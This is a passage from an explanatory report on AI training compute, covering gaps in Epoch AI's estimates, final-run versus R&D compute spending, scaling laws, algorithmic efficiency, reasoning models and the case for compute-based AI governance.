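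GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, two other 2026 models, also appear to have no public estimate, although Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a study of how quickly they respond to long inputs. Some models from 2024 and 2025 are barely better documented. Epoch AI's cost study assumed that the extra training for OpenAI's early reasoning models, such as o1 and o3, took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the model they started from. Claude Opus 4 is missing from the top of the ranking in *Power & grid demand*, although Epoch AI's separate estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP would put it fourth, above GPT-5.

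Missing compute figures affect any trend fitted to the largest models. If a developer keeps the compute of a top-ten model secret, the eleventh-largest model takes its place in the sample, which lowers the fitted line at that date. Leaving out a model too small for the top ten has no effect. Most of the missing figures are recent, so the end of the line is too low and growth looks slower than it was.

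Missing models can noticeably lower the estimated growth rate. Suppose compute really grew 5× a year and the sample was spread evenly over six years, but the known models in the final year had only a third of the compute of the models that should have been included. The fitted line would show growth of about 4.3× a year, a doubling time of 5.7 months instead of 5.2. A smaller sample, such as the top five that Epoch AI now uses, is more sensitive to one missing model.

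Some estimates are based on similar models, as when Epoch AI estimated Grok 4's compute from Grok 3's. If researchers fill gaps by assuming that a developer scaled up as usual, their estimates will tend to confirm the existing trend whatever the developer did. An error in the estimate for one model also carries over to the next. Epoch AI's earlier estimate for Grok 3 was 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, while *Power & grid demand* gives 10^26.5, or about 3 × 10^26.

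### What the final run leaves out

A model's training compute normally excludes experiments, abandoned runs and the compute used for other models that helped produce its training data, though it is hard to say where to draw the line with those other models. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote its training text, but does not settle the question. Amodei evidently thought it mattered, because he added that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "was not trained in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model".

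Reinforcement learning after pretraining is part of the final training run, but estimates can easily omit it. Epoch AI's database has a main column for training compute and, according to the field list on DataHub, a separate one for post-training compute, so a trend fitted to the main column may miss part of the total. This omission mattered little when post-training took 1% of the total, but it matters more for reasoning models.

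*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared the cost of final runs with three companies' total spending on compute for research and development (R&D). Two of them, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese AI companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The last column is the share multiplied by the spending.

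| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu matched each spending period with the models released one quarter later, because companies pay for a model's development before releasing it. They took the FLOP totals mostly from Epoch AI's database and converted them into dollars:

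cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The chips were mostly H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% utilisation for pretraining and $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, and drew 50,000 random combinations of the inputs to see how the result varied. Utilisation is lower during reinforcement learning because the model spends much of its time generating answers. The article gives 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix.

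The MiniMax share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is a lower bound, because Denain and Wu could not also remove the research spending on Hailuo. The twelve-month spending total of $141 million may also be too low. In a separate breakdown of company costs, Epoch AI gives MiniMax's R&D compute as $142 million for the first nine months of 2025. If that is right, the share must be lower than 22.6%.

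The OpenAI figure combines $3 billion for training with research costs that OpenAI spreads over several years, at $1 billion a year. Epoch AI assumed a two-year period, which puts research spending at $2 billion. If the period were four years, research spending would be $4 billion, and the share spent on final runs would fall to about 7%. Journalists got the OpenAI figures from documents shown to investors in September 2024, so the figures include projections for the rest of the year.

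Denain and Wu measured spending rather than operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If OpenAI's experiments had half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would account for about 18% of its R&D FLOP instead of 9.6%, still a minority.

These shares imply that total R&D compute cost 4 to 10 times as much as the final runs. Cottier and colleagues had estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, but they looked at individual models, while Denain and Wu included basic research and models the companies never released.

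The gap between final-run compute and total development compute can also change over time. GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took more compute to develop overall, because OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A trend in final runs can therefore show a slowdown while research compute is still growing quickly.

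Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier can skip some experiments by learning from the leaders' published work or by training on the output of their models. If so, these companies would put a larger share of their spending into final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not. Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to test the idea.

### Problems with counting FLOP

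A FLOP count doesn't account for numerical precision, so it misses the shift to shorter number formats. Multiplying 8-bit numbers takes less energy than multiplying 32-bit ones. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes an eightfold improvement in the power needed for training over ten years to the adoption of lower-precision formats.

Adjusting for number format has a modest effect on the growth rate. If developers had moved from 32-bit to 8-bit arithmetic over ten years, weighting each operation by its number of bits would reduce growth in training compute from 4.4× to about 3.8× a year. The format matters more for a single chip. Denain and Wu give the H800's peak as 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s in the 16-bit format and 1.513 × 10^15 in the 8-bit one, so using the wrong format would shift a hardware-based estimate by about 50%.

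Peak speed is also a poor guide to how much work a chip does. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but moves data more slowly to and from memory and between chips, so Denain and Wu assumed lower utilisation for it than Epoch AI normally does. Even on unrestricted chips, Meta reported utilisation of only 38% to 43% when training its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

Memory speed matters most when a model generates text, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each new token. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6× in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6×. Peak FLOP/s may become a worse guide to training capacity as developers use more reinforcement learning, which involves generating a lot of text.

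Some critics go further and argue that FLOP/s can no longer be used to compare chips. Chips from Groq, for example, keep the model's data in memory on the chip. They use none of the separate high-bandwidth memory that analysts track, yet move data about 15 times as fast as Nvidia's B200. Other designs perform larger mathematical steps than ordinary matrix multiplication, so their makers may count operations differently. These critics argue that if several designs compete, each will need its own measure of progress.

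This objection is stronger for measures of chip supply, such as H100-equivalents, than for the training compute of a particular model. A given network design needs the same multiplications and additions on any chip, so researchers can still count operations from the design. The objection does apply when they have to estimate compute from the hardware, as they do for most undisclosed models. The unit has worked so far largely because developers have used similar chips. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, the H100 accounted for most of the compute used to train notable models.

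### Who produces the figures

Most published figures on training compute come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. Its database covers more than 3,700 models, and Stanford University's AI Index and the British government cite its research. Other publishers often reuse the same numbers. For example, *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* shows frontier training compute growing exponentially, but its chart plots the largest value so far in Epoch AI's database. Finding the same trend on several websites is therefore not independent confirmation.

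Epoch AI's work is fairly easy to check, because anyone can download the database, read how researchers estimated each entry and report mistakes. Some of the process is automated, and a language model that sorts models by number format made errors in 4% of a test set of 192. The summaries can also be out of date. In September 2026, an overview on Epoch AI's website still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. But it also gave the largest data centre as about 700,000 H100-equivalents, less than half the size of the one that Epoch AI reported in November. The page is therefore weak evidence that nobody had trained a larger model.

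Several kinds of evidence do not depend on the database:

- Developers sometimes publish their own totals or enough detail to calculate them, as OpenAI did for GPT-3. This is the best check, but it is now rare for leading models.
- OpenAI's 2018 analysis used its own estimates, many of which Amodei and Hernandez checked with the models' developers. It covers only models up to 2017.
- Executives' statements about cost or hardware, such as Amodei's and Brockman's, can rule out some estimates but are usually vague.
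- Stock market filings give the spending of a whole company over a period, though they don't divide it between training runs.

Agreement between outside estimates is weaker evidence when they may share a source. *Slowdown After 2028* gives the speed of the cluster that trained GPT-4 as 7.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, the cluster would have needed about 80 days to perform the 2 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates. That is a plausible length for a training run, but the cluster speed and the FLOP estimate may both come from the same leaked information. Company filings are less prone to this problem, and Denain and Wu hope to repeat their analysis if OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, go public.

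## How well does training compute predict what a model can do?

Among models built in similar ways at about the same time, more training compute usually goes with higher scores on broad tests. But the compute needed for a given score falls every year, and it fell sharply after September 2024, when developers began to release models trained to reason step by step. Most people who follow training compute treat it as a more general guide to ability than this evidence supports, as Amodei and Hernandez did in 2018. Henshall (2023), in *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*, wrote in Time magazine that compute, data and algorithms "predictably" drive progress in AI capabilities.

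### Scaling laws

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave that token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how loss depends on scale. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When a compute budget was well divided between model size and training length, the loss followed a power law:

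L = (C₀ / C)^0.050, with C₀ ≈ 3.1 × 10^8 pfs-days

Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11% (10^−0.050 ≈ 0.89). On this formula, one pfs-day gives a loss of 2.66 and ten give 2.37, which raises the typical probability that the model assigns to the right token (e^−L) from 7.0% to 9.4%. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times. If compute grew 5× a year, that would take almost nine years.

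Each tenfold increase in training compute cuts the loss by the same 11%, but takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Kaplan and colleagues call these diminishing returns. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, told Henshall that researchers had realised around 2010 that with bigger models "you will actually not get diminishing returns". The two statements are compatible if Sevilla meant that the gains don't stop.

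The power law can't hold forever, because nobody can predict text perfectly, so the loss has to level off above zero. Kaplan and colleagues also found a contradiction in their results. Their recipe put most of any extra compute into larger models and used only about 1.8 times as much text for each tenfold increase in compute. They calculated that models would run short of data at roughly 10^4 pfs-days, give or take a factor of ten. GPT-4 was later trained with about 23 times that much, but by then researchers had a different recipe.

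The new recipe came from DeepMind, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They fitted the loss with a formula that treats model size N and training tokens D separately:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, and the other two terms are the errors from having too few parameters and too little data. Compute is about 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose how to divide it between N and D. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways and got similar answers.

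| For ten times the compute | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 5.4× | 1.9× |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | about 3.2× | about 3.2× |

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" traces part of its disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model's parameters. Engineers lower this rate as training proceeds, and Kaplan and colleagues lowered it on the same schedule for every run, whatever its length. This made short training look worse than it was and skewed their result towards bigger models.

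To test their recipe, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher, about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. It also outscored Megatron-Turing NLG, a larger model, by 77.4% to 76.6% on a test of predicting a passage's last word, although Megatron-Turing NLG took about 1.5 times as much compute by the 6ND formula.

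Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they compared only one pair of large runs, but that pair shows that equal compute can produce quite different models. They estimate that a model of GPT-3's size should have been trained with 12 to 14 times the compute OpenAI used.

Scaling laws are also fits to data. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, write that no earlier theory could predict the exponents for a modern language model. Their theory derives the exponent for data from two statistical properties of text. It matches experiments on two text collections, but only for models whose performance is limited by the amount of training data. Extending the curves far beyond the measured range therefore assumes that the pattern continues.

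### From loss to abilities

Most people care about a model's loss only as an indicator of what the model can do. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide sudden changes in what models can do, and said that researchers still had to check whether lower loss meant better performance on useful tasks.

*Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (Yue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason why a model's loss can fall without its answers improving. Loss depends on the probability of the correct token, but a program that always prints the most likely token needs only the correct one to rank first. Suppose a wrong token has a probability of 35%. If training raises the correct token from 10% to 30%, the loss on that token falls by almost half, but the printed answer is still wrong. A further rise to 36% would lower the loss much less, but could make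 the answer right. The paper uses a measure based on ranking to help explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that as models grow, scores on some tasks rise steadily, others level off and a few get worse, even while average loss falls smoothly. When they predicted accuracy on 66 tasks, a standard S-shaped curve was off by 3.56 percentage points on average, and a neural network that also used the loss on individual tokens and the accuracy of earlier models was off by 1.99 points. Both errors are small, but both methods need far more information than a compute total.

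Forecasters without such information did worse. In 2021, 73 experienced forecasters predicted that the best MMLU score would reach 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues reported a score of 67.6% from a model trained with no more compute than Gopher.

### Comparing finished models

To compare models on many abilities at once, Epoch AI combines benchmark results into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D:

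score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and α_b sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They made no assumption about compute, so the index can be used for a fair test of how compute relates to ability. The published version of the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

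The cleanest comparison is between models of different sizes from one developer at one time. Epoch AI gives these scores for two of Meta's Llama families:

| Family | Release | Parameters (billions) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 7 / 13 / 34 / 70 | 98 / 106 / 105 / 114 |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 8 / 70 / 405 | 115 / 125 / 129 |

If Meta trained every model in a family on the same amount of text, compute was proportional to parameters. On that assumption, ten times the compute added about 15 points in Llama 2 and an average of 8 in Llama 3.1, where most of the gain came below 70 billion parameters. The score of Llama 2's 34-billion-parameter model doesn't follow the order of model size, but each score has an uncertainty interval several points wide.

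Across developers, the pattern is similar but looser. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that scores on two benchmarks rise with compute, but newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 beat older ones trained with the same amount. The comparison leaves out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because it lacks compute estimates for them. Scores for small models are also less complete because evaluators prioritize frontier models, according to the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

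Epoch AI describes general capability as strongly correlated with both training compute and release date. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so it is hard to tell how much compute contributes. Epoch AI also reports that the median correlation between a single benchmark and its capability index is 0.90, and the lowest is 0.46. These correlations are partly circular because the index is made from those benchmarks.

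In 2024 Epoch AI called compute "the best predictor of broad AI capabilities we have" and credited about two-thirds of a decade's progress in language models to scale. The estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a study of about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. They found that better methods had done as much since 2014 as 22,000 times more compute would have done. Over the same years physical compute grew about a million-fold. Together these make a 22-billion-fold increase, and physical compute's share is

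log(10^6) / log(2.2 × 10^10) ≈ 0.58

Ho and colleagues put compute's share of the combined growth from compute and better methods at "slightly under two-thirds", though it is nearer three-fifths. Current growth rates give almost the same share. If compute grows 5× a year and methods improve 3×, it is log 5 / log 15 ≈ 0.59.

The same paper also splits the gains using Shapley values, which average what each factor adds over every possible order of introducing the factors. This approach attributes 60% to 95% of the improvement to scale. Between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3, for example, more parameters and more data account for about 93%. The share therefore depends heavily on how it is calculated, and developers often introduced bigger runs and better methods together, which makes their effects hard to separate. "Performance" here means loss on text from Wikipedia and newspapers, so the study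 did not measure how much scale contributed to skills such as writing software.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Researchers measure improvements in methods by how much less compute a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes an early attempt in 2020, when Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown rebuilt 15 popular image-recognition models. The best needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to match its accuracy, so efficiency doubled every 16 months.

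How much progress is credited to better methods depends on the performance level the researcher picks. If the target is easy, the older method can reach it with a little more compute, so progress in methods looks small. If the target is hard, the older method might need an enormous amount of compute or never reach it, so better methods seem to explain nearly all of the improvement.

Ho and colleagues (2024) avoid choosing a single target by adding time to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. They assume that each parameter and each token becomes more effective at a constant yearly rate, which they estimate from the data. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7× fall per year, which most people round to 3×, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.3×.

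Effective compute combines the two trends by counting a run in the FLOP of an earlier year:

effective compute = physical compute × g^(t − t₀)

Here g is the factor by which efficiency grows each year, and t − t₀ is the number of years since the base year. If a capability took 10^25 FLOP in the base year and efficiency triples every year, the same capability takes 10^25 / 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP two years later. A developer who still uses 10^25 FLOP then gets the equivalent of 9 × 10^25 FLOP in the base year.

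How much compute a new method saves can depend on the size of the training run, but the formula treats every method as equally useful at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured the savings from each innovation at different scales. For tiny models, with performance matching a transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP, all the innovations together cut the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the main type of language network before the transformer. The savings grew with scale. At the compute levels of 2023, the switch to the transformer accounted for 72% of the gains (on a logarithmic scale), and the change from Kaplan's recipe to Hoffmann's accounted for most of the rest.

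Efficiency may therefore improve in occasional jumps with slow years between them, so a smooth yearly rate can mislead over a short period. Ho and colleagues (2024) attribute a much smaller share of the gains since 2014 to the transformer, about a fifth. They also caution that no comparison in their data shows savings close to 22,000-fold, and that a very small modern model may not be able to match a large old one.

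Estimates from late 2025 onwards are mostly higher, and they disagree widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, lists three that are close to the old rate:

- the 8-month halving time from Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper
- a guess of about 4× a year by Amodei
- a rate of about 3× a year that other researchers worked out from the falling prices of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

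Ho and colleagues (2025) used the capability index in place of loss. In an appendix, they report reductions in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability of between 2× and 400×, with a median of about 10× a year, but call these figures unreliable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, gives a higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of ability with the least compute, and finds that the compute needed fell by 16× to 60× a year.

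The choice of rate matters a great deal. For a capability that first took 10^25 FLOP:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year (FLOP) | After two years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 16× | 6.3 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^22 |
| 60× | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 |

Part of the gap comes from what the studies count. MIRI's analysis includes post-training, and its period covers the arrival of reasoning models, which reduced the pretraining compute needed roughly tenfold. A tenfold gain within two years multiplies the yearly rate by about 3.2. Without that gain, the range of 16× to 60× would be about 5× to 19×.

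In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one reader thought the figure was too high because newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks or to have seen the questions. The reader also objected to counting reasoning training. The author replied that reasoning is an improvement in method, as the transformer was, but acknowledged that the comparison may be unfair if newer models use more compute when they answer.

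Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the total for GPT-4, which came out 22 months earlier. R1 scores 13.5 points higher on the index, so matching GPT-4 would have taken even less. This implies that the compute needed to match GPT-4 fell by at least 2.4× a year, which rules out only the lowest estimates of the rate.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, and possibly by a factor of ten or more. It warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change an estimate by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that much of the gain may come from better training data, in which case "algorithmic progress" is the wrong name.

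### Reasoning models

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. They were trained with more reinforcement learning than earlier models, and they also differ in writing out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Writing these steps uses compute at inference, when people use the model, so it doesn't count towards training compute.

The index has risen faster since then. According to Epoch AI, its top score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The best non-reasoning score rose from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 137.6 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The best reasoning score rose from 136.6 for o1-mini to 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

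Growth in training compute did not speed up as much as growth in the index. If frontier training compute grew 5× a year throughout, a tenfold increase took about 17 months. The index would then have risen about 9 points per tenfold increase at its older pace and about 20 at its newer one.

Pairs of related models show the effect more directly. DeepSeek built R1 by training its V3 model further, and released it less than a month after V3. V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7, a gain that took non-reasoning models about a year. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3 that are the same size, and the reasoning version scores 5.7 points higher.

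Extra compute at inference can help even a reasoning model. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of several models, which use more compute on each answer. In five pairs of standard and Pro versions, from o3 in 2025 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, the Pro version scores 0.3 to 3 points higher. The intervals overlap, so no single pair proves much, but the Pro version is ahead in all five.

The 14-point rate may overstate how quickly models are becoming more useful on tasks that are harder to mark, because many benchmarks use questions whose answers a computer can check, and reinforcement learning works best on such questions. Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper also found that developers specialise. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on images.

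The table lists estimated training compute and index scores for seven models. It leaves out Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Epoch AI inferred that model's compute from its benchmark scores.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Reasoning | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | no | 126.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4 × 10^24 | yes | 139.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | yes | 141.8 |
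| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 4 × 10^26 | no | 137.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | yes | 143.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | yes | 146.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6 × 10^25 | yes | 150.0 |

GPT-4.5 was trained with about 100 times as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 and came out a month later, but scores two points lower. GPT-5 was probably trained with a sixth of GPT-4.5's compute, but scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI and its risks, also uses GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 as its example of rising efficiency, and notes that GPT-5 does better on a benchmark of PhD-level science questions too.

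The scores of four of the reasoning models, from DeepSeek-R1 to Grok 4, rise with training compute, but the models were also released in that order. Grok 4 used about 125 times as much compute as R1 and scores 7 points higher, but at 14 points a year the frontier would have risen 6 or 7 points between their releases anyway. These models are therefore weak evidence that more compute raised the scores.

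Training compute still matters. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.5 are both non-reasoning models, released two months apart. V3 can't have used more than R1's total of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and GPT-4.5, with about a hundred times the compute, scores 4.5 points higher. But a single total now combines pretraining and reinforcement learning, which improve performance by very different amounts per FLOP, and it leaves out the compute that the developer or customer uses for each answer.

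### At one date, across years, and for single skills

Training compute is most useful for comparing developers at the same point in time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can catch up through efficiency, by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Invention and copying help the leaders about as much as their rivals, because the leaders also have talented researchers and can read published work. Distillation might reduce the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The essay concludes that compute is the biggest factor determining which companies can compete at the frontier.

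That conclusion is about all of a company's compute, most of which goes into experiments. A company with ten times the compute can test more ideas, so its models may be better for reasons not reflected in the compute used for any final training run. This would explain how compute can decide which company leads even though the training compute of the leading models predicts their ranking so poorly.

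The compute needed to reach a given capability falls over time, so a training compute figure is a poor guide to capability without a date. GPT-4, the largest known training run in March 2023, used 2 × 10^25 FLOP. By early 2025, a model trained with a fifth of that compute was well ahead of GPT-4. Nobody can say within a factor of ten how fast the compute requirement is falling now.

For a single skill, compute can mislead even among models of the same age. Many of the abilities that worry people about AI, such as finding weaknesses in software, are particular skills, and a developer can train for them directly. Distillation gives an example with harmless ones. DeepSeek's engineers trained several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model on R1's output, and Epoch AI compares the results on a competition maths exam (AIME), a broader set of maths problems (MATH) and the science questions mentioned above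 (GPQA):

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, small | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled model loses most of R1's ability on the competition exam and scores little better on the science questions than the 25% expected from guessing, but it keeps most of R1's score on the broader maths problems. Distilling R1 takes only about 4 billion tokens of its output, which adds very little to the small model's training compute. Someone who knew only that total would correctly expect poor science results but would greatly underestimate the model's ability in maths.

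## How did the measurements become an argument for governing AI through compute?

In 2018 and 2019 the OpenAI researchers asked for early safety work and more academic funding, not for rules based on how much compute a training run uses. From 2021, researchers, including some who had helped produce the measurements, used the same trend to argue for compute governance, which means using access to computing power, or information about it, as a tool of AI policy. Girish Sastry, first author of the 2019 addendum, and Lennart Heim, a co-author of the 2022 study of compute trends, later led the writing of the most detailed case for it, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

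### The argument in five steps

Different writers stress different parts of the argument, but put together it runs like this:

1. The compute used to train the largest models grows several-fold every year.
2. Models trained with more compute are more capable.
3. The most capable models are therefore the most expensive to train.
4. Only a few developers can afford to train them.
5. A rule that applies above a certain amount of training compute therefore reaches those developers early and spares everyone else.

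The trend data are enough for the claim about growth, but every other claim needs further evidence.

| Claim | What the trend data show | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows fast | Growth of 4× to 5× a year for the largest models | Nothing for the past; forecasts of money and chip supply for the future |
| Capability follows compute | Nothing, because they contain no measure of capability | Scaling laws and benchmark results |
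| The most capable models cost the most | How much compute the largest runs take | Prices of compute, and the link between compute and capability |
| Few developers can make them | How many known models are near the top | Companies' budgets and their access to chips |
| A compute rule reaches those developers and spares the rest | Which known models fall above a given line | A way to count compute in advance and check it |

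The largest training runs have become more expensive because their compute has grown faster than compute has become cheaper. This is true whether training compute doubled every 3.4 months, every six months or every ten, since the performance a dollar buys doubles only about every 21 months. The exact growth rate does affect how soon models cross a fixed legal limit and how soon companies run out of money.

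The argument also depends on an assumption missing from the five steps, that the most capable models are the most dangerous. If they weren't, a rule could reach the few richest developers and still miss most of the risk. Data on training compute can't settle whether this assumption is true, and much of the later debate is about it.

### From a trend to a proposal

Heim made an early version of the case in his 2021 series *Transformative AI and Compute*, where he also published the 6.2-month doubling time. He used the growth trend as evidence that compute mattered. He argued that compute could be controlled because AI hardware takes up physical space, uses a lot of energy and comes from a concentrated supply chain, and he thought this made it a good candidate for governance. He suggested, for example, restricting access for developers who neglect safety.

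Two years later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, proposed regulating general-purpose models whose capabilities could threaten public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The regulation would include safety standards, registration and reporting requirements, and some means of enforcement, possibly including licences. They wanted the rules to cover development as well as use, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and a model can spread quickly through theft or open release. Developers would therefore need to know before training whether a planned model falls under the rules.

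No reliable method existed for predicting a planned model's capabilities. In an appendix, Anderljung and colleagues suggested the simple option of covering any general-purpose model trained with more than a set amount of compute, such as 10^26 FLOP. Such a rule is objective, and developers already plan their compute in advance. A company that can pay for that much compute can probably also pay to comply. Anderljung and colleagues made no definite recommendation, however, and said none of the definitions they considered seemed fully satisfying.

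Their proposal also did not depend on compute continuing to grow at the same rate. Citing Lohn and Musser, they acknowledged that the growth might be unsustainable, but expected the most capable models to need vast amounts of compute even if it slowed. They listed as an open assumption that training would remain expensive. If millions of people could build such models, they wrote, governments might need to concentrate on regulating how people use them and on defending against dangerous uses.

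In 2024, Sastry and colleagues extended the argument from a single rule to a whole field of policy. They compared compute with the other inputs to AI and found four properties that make it easier to govern:

- Officials can detect it. A large AI cluster has tens of thousands of chips and can draw as much power as tens of thousands of US households. Finding a data centre doesn't reveal which models it trains, though, and a government could hide one underground.
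- Its owner can exclude people from it. A cloud company can cut off a customer, but nobody can recall a published algorithm. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method and failed.
- People can measure it. Chips have known speeds and can be counted, which is not true of researchers' talent.
- Its supply chain is concentrated. A single manufacturer makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips.

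These are mostly properties of chips, not of the training totals that Epoch AI estimates. A reporting rule doesn't depend on outside estimates, because even a secretive company knows how much compute it used. A regulator who suspected a false report would still need another way to check it, such as cloud companies' billing records.

To show why compute matters, Sastry and colleagues cite a six-month doubling time and 350-million-fold growth over 13 years. The figures roughly agree, since growth of that size means a doubling every 5.5 months. A chart caption beside them gives a doubling time of 1.8 months for the years before 2010, which must be a slip for 1.8 years. They also argue that companies don't use so much compute "for frivolous reasons". This is weak evidence for a link between compute and capability, because it shows only what companies expect. Sastry and colleagues rely more on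 scaling laws, which they warn are not always reliable for individual tasks.

A month after that paper appeared, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, projected the trends forward in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024). He estimated that by the late 2020s or early 2030s the largest models could use about 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, or about a million times as much once better algorithms are counted. He thought large technology companies could pay for this without government help. The compute used in the largest publicly known training run grew about 4× a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. At that pace it would reach 1,000 times GPT-4's compute in early 2028, so the projection was reasonable, although no run larger than Grok 4's has become public.

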